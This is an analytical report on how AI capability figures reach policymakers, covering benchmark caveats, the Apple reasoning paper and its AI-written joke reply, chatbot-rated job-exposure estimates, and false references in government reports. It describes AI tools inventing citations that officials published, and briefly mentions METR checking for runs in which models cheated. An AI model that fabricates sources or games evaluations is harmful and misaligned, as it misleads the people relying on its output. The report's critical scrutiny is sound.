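Another condition that gets lost is the effort setting. Many current models let users pay for more computation on a question. Voss reports that Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from several tests, with 65. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* shows that the model earned this score at its maximum setting, where an average task took 44 minutes and cost $26.54, the most of the 73 models compared on cost. If an agency bought the model after reading the score but ran it on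 a cheaper setting, the score would not apply.

A model's measured time horizon also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and on the limits set on time and text. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization chooses a scaffold for each model, adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the model six times on each real task within those limits. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated and check whether the limits gave it enough time and text to finish.

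Estimates of what AI can do also depend on the success rate required. The *International AI Safety Report* said that AI agents could reliably do about half an hour of coding work as of February 2026. That same month, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate. These statements can both be true, partly because "reliably" is a much stricter standard than half the time. An AI-written summary that leaves out the standard could give a minister either figure and cite a good source for it.

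Succeeding "half the time" doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every task. METR reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew only the horizon might expect to get a good result by rerunning any failed task, but on many tasks the agent would fail again.

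The hours in a 27-hour horizon measure how long the task would take a person, and AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR has repeatedly corrected the most tempting misreading, which is that an agent can work alone for 27 hours.

### Errors towards overstatement

Stale claims make models look weaker than they are, but readers who correct for this by assuming more ability can overcorrect. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. After the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called that forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is much closer to the January guess. The comparison is imperfect, because METR had changed its tasks and measured only public models, but the revised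 forecast may well have been further off than the original.

The more common overstatement is probably to treat a score on tidy tasks as a measure of general ability. METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can mark most of the answers, but most jobs depend on other people and on knowledge nobody has written down. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's eight-hour day. It also reports that its agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

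The November update included some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In a similar check at Epoch AI, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the organization, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

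Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap. Some forecasters estimate time horizons for new models by converting their scores on Epoch's index to METR's scale. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, these estimates are 33 times the task length that OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times Google's. The ratios are rough because they compare extrapolations, not METR's measurements, with a different kind of task, and because some of the jobs that staff give an agent may be impossible for anyone. Still, a factor of 33 is larger than the error from using a year-old figure, and in the opposite direction.

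### The Apple paper and the joke reply

In June 2025, a dispute about whether AI models can reason produced a technical analysis that was largely AI-written, partly right and widely misunderstood.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, researchers at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on puzzles of increasing difficulty. Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, quotes the abstract, which reports "a complete accuracy collapse beyond certain complexities". Past a certain point, the models also wrote less working for harder puzzles, although they had tokens (the pieces of text in which a model reads and writes) to spare. Many readers took this as evidence that the models match patterns and do not really reason.

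The reply, dated June 10, was Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Alex Lawsen thanks Claude Opus, Anthropic's model, for "doing the bulk of the writing". According to The Decoder, he later said that the paper was a joke, full of errors, and that its popularity was "kind of scary".

But one of its criticisms was sound. Apple's tests included river-crossing puzzles, in which a group has to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat for three, these puzzles have no solution for more than five pairs of people. Apple set puzzles with six or more pairs and marked the models wrong for failing to solve them. According to the reply's contribution note, Lawsen noticed this, not Claude.

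The criticism does not affect Apple's results on the Tower of Hanoi, where the reply contains an error. The puzzle starts with a stack of disks of different sizes on one of three pegs. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *N* disks, the player moves the *N* − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest once, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. The smallest number of moves is therefore *M*(*N*) = 2*M*(*N* − 1) + 1, which gives 2^*N* − 1, so eight disks need 255 moves.

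The first version of the reply argued that the models had failed because they ran out of tokens. Its formula for the number of tokens required for *N* disks was 5(2^*N* − 1)², plus a little overhead. Squaring the number of moves makes sense only if the model has to write out its whole list again at every step. For eight disks the formula gives 325,125 tokens, far above the 64,000 limit the reply used for some of the models. Listing the 255 moves once, at about ten tokens each, takes about 2,550.

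The first version also miscalculated the limits that follow from its own formula. A limit of 64,000 tokens allows √(64,000/5), or about 113 moves. Six disks need 63 moves and seven need 127, so the largest solvable puzzle has six disks, but the reply gave seven to eight. With 100,000 tokens, the largest solvable puzzle has seven disks, but the reply gave eight.

Readers pointed out that the models did not in fact repeat their lists, and Lawsen published a second version:

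| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens needed for *N* disks | 5(2^*N* − 1)² | 10(2^*N* − 1) |
| Tokens needed for 8 disks | 325,125 | 2,550 |
| Stated limit with 64,000 tokens | 7–8 disks | 12–13 disks |
| Stated limit with 100,000 tokens | 8 disks | 13 disks |
| Why models fail | They run out of room | They choose to stop early |

The new formula correctly rises in proportion to the number of moves. The strict limits are 12 disks for 64,000 tokens and 13 for 100,000, though the real limits would be somewhat lower because the models' working also uses tokens. But this correction undermines the reply's main argument, because most of the models had failed before nine disks, where a full list needs only about 5,000 tokens, and Apple had reported that they had room left. Version 2 concedes that the failures came well before the limits and suggests that the models decided to stop.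 Its evidence is a social media post in which a model wrote that it would stop to keep its answer short. The reply then says that "the high-level conclusion remains unchanged".

A person, rather than Claude, seems to have introduced the squared formula, the reply's best-known mistake. Lawsen says in a footnote that Claude's draft had correctly assumed linear growth, and that someone who read the draft before publication suggested the assumption behind the error. A person also found the reply's best point. In the reference list, the entry for the Apple paper carries the identifier of DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, which METR's note on time horizons cites correctly with the same identifier. This is a misattributed reference, and its origin is unknown.

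The reply describes one experiment, in which several models had to write a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. It reports "very high accuracy" without giving a number, and acknowledges in a footnote that there were too few trials for a strong statistical test. The question behind the experiment is serious. Lawrence Chan of METR argued, according to The Decoder, that a model that can write such a program understands the task in a way that matters. Others think that writing down a procedure and carrying out thousands of steps without error are different abilities.

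That second view appeared in another paper, *The Illusion of the Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, within two weeks of the joke. Economist Writing Every Day's *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025) reproduces its abstract, which calls the reply "a compelling critique" by "Opus and Lawsen" and accepts that the reply invalidated Apple's most severe claims. The blog lists the new paper's authors as Pro and Dantas. "Pro" may be another model's name, like "C. Opus", Claude's pen name on the reply, but the name is the only evidence for that.

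The pen name may also explain why the notice for a paper-reading session, Arize's *Extra Spicy Morning Paper Review*, wrongly attributed the reply to "someone at Anthropic". In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, the blogger codepydog called the reply an important commentary and misspelled its author's name as "Lawson".

On June 16, *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025) quoted Lawsen's explanation that he had meant the reply as obvious satire. A researcher had told him that conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about this quality, so the satire was "indistinguishable from what many people are aiming to pass off as legit". Five months later, on November 20, Shin (2025) published notes from a machine-learning journal club that had still discussed the reply as the work of Anthropic researchers. A colleague at Anthropic spotted the mistake,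 and Shin posted a correction six days after the notes.

It is unknown whether any policy document relied on the reply. The people mentioned here who took it seriously were practitioners, bloggers and researchers, who were more likely than most officials to notice that something was wrong.

Some people who did notice the joke overreacted. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus rightly called the reply an error-ridden joke and complained that people were still circulating it as real. He also concluded that Apple's paper "still looks to be basically correct". But the six-pair river crossing is unsolvable despite the joke's errors, so Apple's scores on those puzzles remained meaningless. Both papers also concern models from 2025 or earlier, so an analyst who wants to tell a minister in December 2026 whether frontier models can reason needs newer tests.

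## Capability estimates made by asking a chatbot

Asking a chatbot what AI can do takes far less time and money than running new tests. Two groups have published national estimates of AI's effect on work that rest on such answers. In July 2024, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, used GPT-4 to estimate how much public-sector work AI could do. In October 2025, staff working for US Senator Bernie Sanders used GPT-4.1 to estimate how many American jobs AI and automation could replace. Both groups disclosed that they used AI, but their estimates have no evidence behind them except the model's answers.

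Both groups started from O*NET, a US government database that divides occupations into tasks, such as "Inserts new or repaired tumblers into lock to change combination".

### How the Tony Blair Institute reached a fifth of working time

The institute wrote that relying on experts to judge every task "would make our analysis intractable", according to Card, in *Credible Estimates and Open Science*. It turned to GPT-4 instead. Card and PC Gamer's *The Tony Blair Insitute 'did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results'* (2024) quote enough of the method to reconstruct the main steps:

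1. GPT-4 sorted 19,281 tasks by several features that the institute thought would determine whether AI could do them.
2. The institute used the results to write a new prompt for each task, including an initial assessment of whether AI could probably do it.
3. GPT-4 chose a type of AI tool for the task, estimated how much time it would save, and judged whether it would be worth the cost.
4. The institute applied the savings to British public-sector workers, using a national labour survey, and added them up.

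The institute introduced the features because GPT-4 had "struggled" with some sample tasks without guidance. The hint in the second step may well have improved the answers. But it gave GPT-4 a suggested answer before the model produced its own, so the later round can't serve as a check on the earlier one. The fourth step assumes that a British job involves much the same tasks as its American counterpart.

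The Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024) estimates that AI could partly automate more than 40% of public-sector tasks and save a fifth of workers' time. Its definition of AI includes sensors and advanced robotics as well as chatbots.

To convert time into money, the institute made further assumptions, which it stated. It assumed that 2.3 million workers in short-staffed professions, such as nurses and some teachers, would use the time to work less unpaid overtime and do their jobs better. That reduced the saving available for cuts from a fifth to a sixth. A sixth of the £240 billion public-sector wage bill is £40 billion, close to the institute's figure of £41 billion a year, so the estimate in effect treated each hour saved as an hour's pay saved. Subtracting £4 billion a year in running costs gives the net figure of £37 billion. A sixth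 of nearly six million employees is about a million jobs, although the institute presented cutting them as one option and reinvesting the savings as another.

The Tony Blair Institute acknowledged that language models "may or may not give reliable results". After criticism, it told PC Gamer that it had refined its instructions on about 200 tasks, comparing GPT-4's output with expert assessments and published studies. That is about 1% of the tasks, and its statement did not include how often GPT-4 and the experts agreed. The institute also compared its estimates for two occupations with an experiment on similar work and found them "very close". It had estimated savings of 24.7% for management analysts and 19.5% for project management specialists. This is evidence for the method, but O*NET covers nearly 1,000 occupations, and office analysis is probably among the easiest to estimate correctly.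 Card concluded that the published detail was not enough to replicate the findings.

The institute also told PC Gamer that it had "trained a version of ChatGPT by prompting it", which became "trained its own version of ChatGPT" in the headline. Training changes a model's parameters, but by its own description the institute had written instructions for an existing model.

### How Senate staff reached 97 million jobs

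*The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025) is a report by the minority staff of the Senate's health, education and labour (HELP) committee, who work for Sanders, its senior minority member. The staff describe asking GPT-4.1 to classify 15,638 tasks from 774 occupations by whether AI technology could automate them within ten years: not at all, with a human in the loop, partially, or fully. Their definition of AI technology included "automated machines", which helps explain the figures of 89% for fast food workers and 81% for people who move freight by hand.

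The staff then combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplemental ones. This weighting doesn't account for how long tasks take, so a core task that takes five minutes a week counts as much as one that fills every morning. The staff converted the score into a percentage of workers displaced, multiplied it by the number of people employed in that occupation in 2023, and added up the results. The total was 97 million, more than half of all US jobs.

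The report includes neither the prompt nor the formula that converts GPT-4.1's ratings into scores, and the same ratings can produce very different scores under different formulas. For example, an occupation might have four equally important tasks, one rated as no automation, one as human in the loop, one as partial automation and one as full automation. It scores 25% if only full automation counts and 75% if any automation counts. If a human in the loop counts as a quarter and partial automation as a half, it scores (0 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 1) / 4, or about 44%. The staff also report no comparison of GPT-4.1's ratings with human judgements.

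The staff also seem to have made an arithmetic error after the ratings. In the report's list of the hardest-hit occupations, AI replaces 40% of home health aides (1,574,601 jobs) and 25% of personal care aides (973,098 jobs). Dividing each job count by its percentage gives a workforce of about 3.9 million for each occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes one combined employment figure for the two occupations, about 4 million for 2023, so the staff appear to have counted the same people twice. That would have added between 1.0 and 1.6 million jobs, a small part of the total. The likely cause is a mistake in matching two databases rather than GPT-4.1's answers.

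The staff wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and that the analysis had "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT". They described the result as one possible future, in which corporations push aggressively to replace workers. The report's subtitle, which says AI and automation "Could Destroy Nearly 100 Million U.S Jobs in a Decade", conveys this uncertainty only through the word "Could".

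### From exposed tasks to lost jobs

A task is "exposed" if AI could do it or substantially speed it up. That is a claim about capability, while a forecast of job losses is a claim about what employers will do. Pethokoukis (2025), in *Bernie Sanders' misguided AI jobs panic*, argues that the Senate staff treated exposure as job loss, assuming that if machines could do 60–70% of a job's tasks, 60–70% of the workers would lose their jobs. He admits that the method is unclear and that he may have misread it. Nobody outside the committee can check his reading without the formula the staff used to convert exposure into job losses.

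A hypothetical economy of 1,000 workers shows how much depends on this step. It has 400 clerks with 60% of their tasks exposed, 300 nurses with 40% and 300 cleaners with 20%, and all tasks take equal time.

| Rule for turning exposure into job losses | Clerks | Nurses | Cleaners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A job is lost if at least 65% of its tasks are exposed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A job is lost if at least 50% are exposed | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
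| A job is lost if at least 35% are exposed | 400 | 300 | 0 | 700 |
| The share of jobs lost equals the share of tasks exposed | 240 | 120 | 60 | 420 |
| The same, but AI only halves the time exposed tasks take | 120 | 60 | 30 | 210 |

With a 50% threshold, "60% of tasks exposed" means that every clerk loses their job, even though AI cannot do 40% of their work. Lowering the threshold to 35% increases the total from 400 to 700, and raising it to 65% reduces the total to zero. The Senate staff's percentages vary smoothly between occupations, so their rule was probably more like those in the last two rows, but the totals in those rows still differ by a factor of two.

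The word "exposed" also depends on a threshold. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) counts a task as exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least 25%. A study that required a 50% cut would leave out many of these tasks. The paper found that nearly all jobs had some exposure by 2023/24 but only a minority were heavily affected, so a writer could accurately report either "nearly all" or "a minority" from the same data.

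Even when AI does save time, employment may not fall. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Civil Service* (2025), a minister accepted that "time saving is not productivity". He said studies elsewhere had found that about half of the saved time went on core tasks, a quarter on other strategic and creative work, and a quarter on wellbeing. If the same happened in the public sector, the government would save little on wages unless it also decided to employ fewer people.

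### Where the numbers went

Tony Blair presented his institute's estimate on 9 July 2024, days after Labour won a general election. According to City AM's *Tony Blair urges new government to harness ‘truly revolutionary’ potential of AI*, the programme for the launch conference included two members of the new cabinet, Wes Streeting and Pat McFadden. A companion paper, the Tony Blair Institute's *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State*, valued the one-fifth saving at £10 billion a year by the end of that Parliament and £34 billion by the end of the next. City AM instead reported that the £10 billion would be saved by the end of that year. 404 Media's *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research*, which drew attention to ChatGPT's role, noted that *Politico*, *Forbes* and others had also covered the prediction.

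The £45 billion a year that British ministers later promised from digital technology seems to be a separate estimate from the institute's £37 billion. It comes from the UK government's *State of digital government review*, published in January 2025, and the prime minister, Keir Starmer, used it in a speech, as Pinsent Masons reported. A technology minister explained that officials had analysed the civil service and scaled the results up to the whole public sector, with £36 billion coming from the automation of routine tasks (Civil Service World, *Automating ‘routine tasks’ could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says*).

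The official estimate involved judging how much of each civil service grade's work is routine, including 62% for administrative assistants, and its method was less open than the institute's. Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* reports that *Politico* had to use freedom of information requests to get these percentages, and that the method behind them was not public. The government's former head of AI, Laura Gilbert, told a parliamentary committee that the method was "perfectly good" but also "a guess", according to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*. The Treasury described the £45 billion more cautiously than the speeches did. Asked why the 2025 Spending Review had left it out, the Treasury called it a long-term estimate of potential benefits, in an answer reproduced in Parallel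 Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025).

The clearest policy use of the Senate estimate is in the Senate report itself, which proposes a 32-hour working week, a tax on robots and a requirement that large companies give workers at least 20% of their stock. These proposals do not depend on the figure of 97 million, and most would appeal to the same people if it were 10 million. It is unclear whether any bill or budget has relied on either chatbot estimate.

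### Can a model rate tasks?

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told 404 Media that the Tony Blair Institute "might as well be shaking at Magic 8 ball". PC Gamer quotes her more substantial objection to the two rounds of prompting, which is that "no amount of remixing" turns a model's text into "a sound empirical basis". GPT-4 produced likely text about whether AI could do the 19,281 tasks without trying any of them, and it drew on writing about AI that was already going out of date.

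The institute defended such studies as using ChatGPT "as a form of the wisdom of the crowd", since the model had learned from an enormous number of people. But averaging a crowd's guesses works because different people make different mistakes, which cancel out, whereas one model tends to repeat the same mistake. Suppose each rating has a random error of about 20 percentage points, and the model also overrates every task by 10 points. Averaging over 15,638 tasks shrinks the random error to 20/√15,638, or about 0.16 points, but leaves the 10-point overrating unchanged, so the overall estimate looks precise but is still inaccurate.

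Card doubts that human experts would do much better. He is comfortable saying that current AI alone, without special hardware, cannot fit tumblers into a lock. But another O*NET task involves compiling and analysing data for environmental reports and landscaping plans. People doing that work almost certainly use some form of AI already, and better tools would change the task rather than simply take it over, so it isn't clear what an expert would be estimating. Card complains that much of the mockery of the institute implied that the same guesses would have been respectable coming from people.

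If experts are guessing too, rating by model has some advantages. It is cheap enough to cover a whole economy, and anyone with the prompt and the same model can repeat it, change a definition and see how the total changes. These advantages depend on publishing the prompts and the individual ratings, which would have taken the institute and the Senate staff almost no effort. Pethokoukis asked ChatGPT to assess the Senate report and gleefully quotes its harsh verdict, which is no better as evidence than the ratings he was criticizing.

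Researchers can also measure how often a model agrees with human raters, but the raw percentage can be misleadingly high because some agreement happens by chance. If a person and a model each randomly mark 80% of tasks as beyond AI, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of tasks on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most it could be. If a study with these rates reports 75% agreement, kappa is (75 − 68) / (100 − 68), or about 0.22.

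The recent evidence is mixed and partly indirect. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* used language models to estimate the probability that each task was exposed, and found the resulting index highly reliable, which means the ratings were consistent but not necessarily correct. It also estimated that job postings in the second quarter of 2025 were 5.5% lower than they would have been if hiring patterns from before ChatGPT had continued. Comparing the ratings with later hiring is a better test of them than asking a second model, although other things also affect hiring.

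The studies that used models to judge citations are less reassuring. The AI judge in *DeepTRACE* agreed only moderately with human checkers, and the two judges in *OpenBioRQ* gave clearly different error rates. Job tasks may be easier or harder to judge than citations, but an estimate from a single model could plausibly change a good deal with a different model.

Agreement between the chatbot and people would be even weaker evidence for the Senate estimate, because the Senate staff asked about the next ten years, and two raters who agree about 2035 may only share the same assumptions. The institute asked mainly about AI as it stood in 2024, so someone could in principle check its estimate by giving workers the tools and timing them.

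### The Turing Institute's 41%

A third, similar-looking estimate comes from *Mapping the Potential* (Hashem, Bright and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI. It found that public-sector workers spend about 41% of their time on activities that generative AI could support. The share was 49% in education and 33% in healthcare.

The time data in this estimate come from 1,915 public-sector workers in Great Britain, who kept diaries of their working days in February 2024 for a survey described in *Working time in the public sector* (Nguyen, 2025). These diaries are a clear improvement on applying American task lists to British jobs. According to *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work* (Werner, 2025), the researchers scored 91 activities from 0 to 1 for exposure to generative AI and combined the scores.

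The scoring is harder to assess because the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) does not say whether people, a model or both assigned the scores. It does say that the researchers adapted a scoring guide from an earlier study by OpenAI researchers, who had used both human raters and GPT-4. The researchers adapting it considered the content of each activity, the methods and tools involved, and what the technology could do. Without knowing who or what assigned the scores, it would be wrong to cite the 41% as a human check on the chatbot estimates or to dismiss it as another chatbot estimate.

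The Turing figure of 41% also does not confirm the Tony Blair Institute's "more than 40 per cent". The Turing figure is a share of working time and covers only generative AI, while the Tony Blair Institute's is a share of tasks and includes robots. In June 2025, the UK government's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks* blurred this distinction by describing the Turing figure as "up to 41% of tasks".

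That announcement also included results from a trial in which more than 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The government equated this to a year's work by 1,130 people, which is about 5.7% of the working time of 20,000 staff. GPT-4's ratings had implied a fifth. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Tony Blair Institute assumed full use of many kinds of AI, including machinery, while the trial tested one office assistant. Self-reports are also weak evidence. In a letter published by UK Parliament, a committee called the 26 minutes "curiously specific" and asked how officials had calculated it.

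Use of generative AI in the public sector is still far from universal. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) found that 55% of surveyed UK public-sector workers had used it at work, up from 22% in 2023. In the EU, 65% used it, but only 19% said their organization had adopted AI.

The AI Security Institute has piloted a more direct approach that keeps O*NET's descriptions of work but replaces the ratings with experiments. The institute builds test tasks from the database and has a representative sample of UK workers attempt them under controlled conditions. This costs far more per task than asking GPT-4, so it can't cover 19,000 tasks, but it could show how far a model's ratings are from what people achieve with AI.

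## False references in official documents

The Tony Blair Institute and the US Senate staff disclosed that they had used a chatbot, but South Africa's communications minister learned that his officials had used one on the country's draft AI policy only after journalists checked its reference list. That draft, two reports from the European Union's cybersecurity agency and one from the consulting firm KPMG are the best-known cases of false references in documents about AI or cybersecurity.

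### South Africa's draft AI policy

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies started work on the policy in 2024 and revised it many times. The 86-page draft proposed several new bodies, including an AI Safety Institute and an AI Insurance Superfund that would compensate people harmed by AI.

The draft passed several reviews. On 24 February 2026 the department told Parliament that the draft had cleared a socio-economic impact assessment, according to Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026). The Cabinet approved it on 25 March, and the department published it for comment on 10 April, according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) by the government news agency SAnews. The reviews concerned the policy, and apparently none of the reviewers looked up the references.

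News24's *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) describes how journalists checked the policy's 67 references two weeks after publication and wrote to the editors of some of the journals. They concluded that at least six of the works were made up, but could not establish the exact number. Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University, looked for three of the works and found none.

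At least six of the 67 references, or 9%, were false. The list included submissions to the government's inquiry and other material not presented as coming from a journal, although some accounts, including George's, describe all 67 as academic citations. The share of false references among the academic ones was therefore higher than 9%.

News reports disagree about whether the journals were real. The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy* has real journals and false articles. According to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026), News24 had found that several of the journals were "completely fictitious". News24 printed five of the references, which settles most of the matter:

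| Authors and year given | Journal given | What News24 found |
|---|---|---|
| Babatunde and Mnguni, 2023 | *AI Policy Journal* | No evidence that the journal exists |
| Burman and Sewpersadh, 2022 | *South African Journal of Philosophy* | Real journal; its managing editor said it never published the article |
| Karr and Smith, 2023 | *Journal of African Law* | Real journal; the article is not in the issue cited |
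| Cavaliere, McGregor and Hersh, 2022 | *AI & Society* | Real journal; its editor-in-chief could not find the article |
| Smith and Mahomed, 2021 | *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* | Real journal; its managing editor said it never published the article |

One of the five journals appears to be invented, and the other four are real. Both accounts are therefore wrong. News24 had called "academic journal articles" "completely fictitious", and ITWeb dropped the word "articles". News24 did not describe the sixth reference.

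The department at first played the problem down, telling News24 that it was looking into "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the substance of the policy. But on 26 April the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft. In his statement, which Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* reproduces, he wrote that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and that the "most plausible explanation" was AI-generated citations that nobody had verified.

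At that point AI involvement was only inferred. Four days later the department blamed "irresponsible use of AI tools" and suspended two officials, according to BusinessTech's *Officials suspended over fake AI sources in government policy* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing on 26 May, the department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, said the suspended officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document but had not disclosed this while drafting it.

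Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that Jordan-Dyani traced the false references to a document from Chile that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. She did not say that ChatGPT had invented the references. When the committee's chair asked whether they had entered the policy from that document, she would not confirm it and said the investigation was continuing.

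The Chilean explanation does not fit the references well. Four of the five titles that News24 printed contain the words "South Africa", and the fifth contains "Africa". A Chilean document is unlikely to have contained "Legal Frameworks for AI in South Africa". Someone may have asked a chatbot to adapt the Chilean text to South Africa, and the chatbot may have adapted the references too, but that is a guess. Although the editing with ChatGPT has been admitted, the origin of the false references is still only inferred.

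Malatsi accepted some of the blame. According to ITWeb, he told the committee that "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference" and that the department had no system for detecting undisclosed AI use by staff. Some members of Parliament worried that the two officials were becoming scapegoats for a failure that involved many people.

The department formally withdrew the draft in a notice dated 12 June. A panel of seven unpaid experts is advising on a new version. The department first planned to publish it for comment in January 2027, but the public will now not see it before March, according to Whitehead (2026) in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*. Consultation will therefore restart at least eleven months after it first began. TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reports that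 in late November the officials rewriting the policy told Parliament they had no mandate to brief members on it.

### ENISA's footnotes

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published two reports with faulty footnotes in October and November 2025. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, found that many passages were inconclusive and many links in the footnotes did not work. In one report, 26 of the 492 footnotes were wrong, according to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which relays an investigation by the magazine *Der Spiegel*.

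A dead link is weak evidence of fabrication, because websites often move and delete pages. The Wayback Machine test that Rao and colleagues used would help to tell invented links from expired ones. If the archive held copies of ten out of 26 dead links, for example, only the other 16 could be invented, and even those might include a few real pages that the archive missed. The figure of 26 is a count of wrong footnotes, so citing it as 26 invented sources would be a mistake.

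The form of the links persuaded the researchers that AI was involved. One supposedly led to a Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group, and the address contained the name APT29. Many security companies use that name, but Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard. A language model predicting a likely address could easily combine Microsoft's domain with the group's more common name. A person typing from memory could make the same mistake once, but probably not in a whole series of footnotes.

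ENISA then admitted to *Der Spiegel* that it had used AI for "minor editorial revisions" and attributed the faults to human error. Both claims could be true. A chatbot asked to tidy a list of footnotes may rewrite the links, which can make a correct footnote wrong. But this is also the least embarrassing explanation available to the agency, and it does not establish how many of the 26 were correct before the revision.

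The October report appears to be the agency's annual threat survey, ENISA (2025), which is also the source of a much-repeated figure on AI-supported phishing. Its acknowledgements thank seven colleagues for their input and support, but none of the contributors seems to have tried the links that failed. Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers, said, "All it would have taken was one click." The agency's website now carries version 1.2 of the survey, so quotations from it should give the version number.

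### KPMG's report on AI use

In June 2026, KPMG withdrew a report on the use of AI. On 12 June, Hale (2026) wrote in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* that the report contained false references, and included a warning from GPTZero that such references are becoming more common. GPTZero, a Canadian company that makes AI-detection software, has the skills to find such errors and a commercial interest in publicizing them.

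"Chock-full" doesn't specify how many references were false, so the case can't be compared with South Africa's or ENISA's. A detection company's verdict would also count only as inferred AI involvement, however many references turned out to be false. The case is relevant because officials commission and read reports by large consulting firms, and a report on how organizations use AI is the sort of document that ends up in a government briefing.

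### Cases on other subjects

Most of the other documented cases involve documents that are not about AI. They matter because the same kinds of writers and reviewers produced and approved those documents.

Within days of the AI policy's withdrawal, News24 checked a second South African document, a white paper on immigration from the Department of Home Affairs. Of its 148 references, 102 were fake or did not exist, allAfrica reported. The department suspended two senior officials and hired two law firms to run the disciplinary hearings and check every policy document it has written since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

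The most careful count of false references comes from a US court case. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services told organizations applying for teen pregnancy prevention grants that they had to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works, and supported the idea with seven footnotes. Several grant recipients and other groups sued. One of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, looked up each reference and described the results in a sworn declaration. Two of the articles did not exist. Three more had real authors and titles close to those of real articles, but the journals named had never published them. The real articles with similar titles did not support the department's claims either, and one was about sexually transmitted infections in adults with multiple partners. Talmor did not challenge the other two references.

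In *Hennepin County v. HHS*, decided on 19 August 2026, Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the studies "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions" for which the department cited them. He called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" but did not find that the department had used AI. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), which quotes this passage from page 46 of the opinion, goes a little further than the judge by stating that five of the seven footnotes "were not real". Two were fabricated and three were misattributed.

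Deloitte, another large consulting firm, has two entries in the table below. The Australian government paid it about A$440,000, or roughly US$290,000, to review an automated system for penalizing welfare recipients. After Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, found invented references and an invented quotation from a court judgment, Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment. Any report of a US$290,000 refund is wrong, because that was the price of the whole contract.

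| Document | What was false | Who found it | AI involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US children's health report, May 2025 | At least seven studies that do not exist | Journalists | Marked |
| Deloitte's welfare review for Australia, July 2025 | Invented works and an invented quotation from a judgment | An academic | Admitted after publication |
| Deloitte's health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, May 2025 | At least four references | Journalists | Admitted, for a few references only |
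| Newfoundland and Labrador's education plan, August 2025 | At least 15 references | Journalists | Inferred |
| South African immigration white paper, 2026 | 102 of 148 references | Journalists | Inferred |
| US teen pregnancy grant notices, June 2026 | Five of seven references: two fabricated, three misattributed | Opposing lawyers | Inferred |
| Academics' submission to an Australian Senate inquiry into consulting firms, 2023 | Invented scandals involving KPMG and Deloitte | The firms | Admitted |

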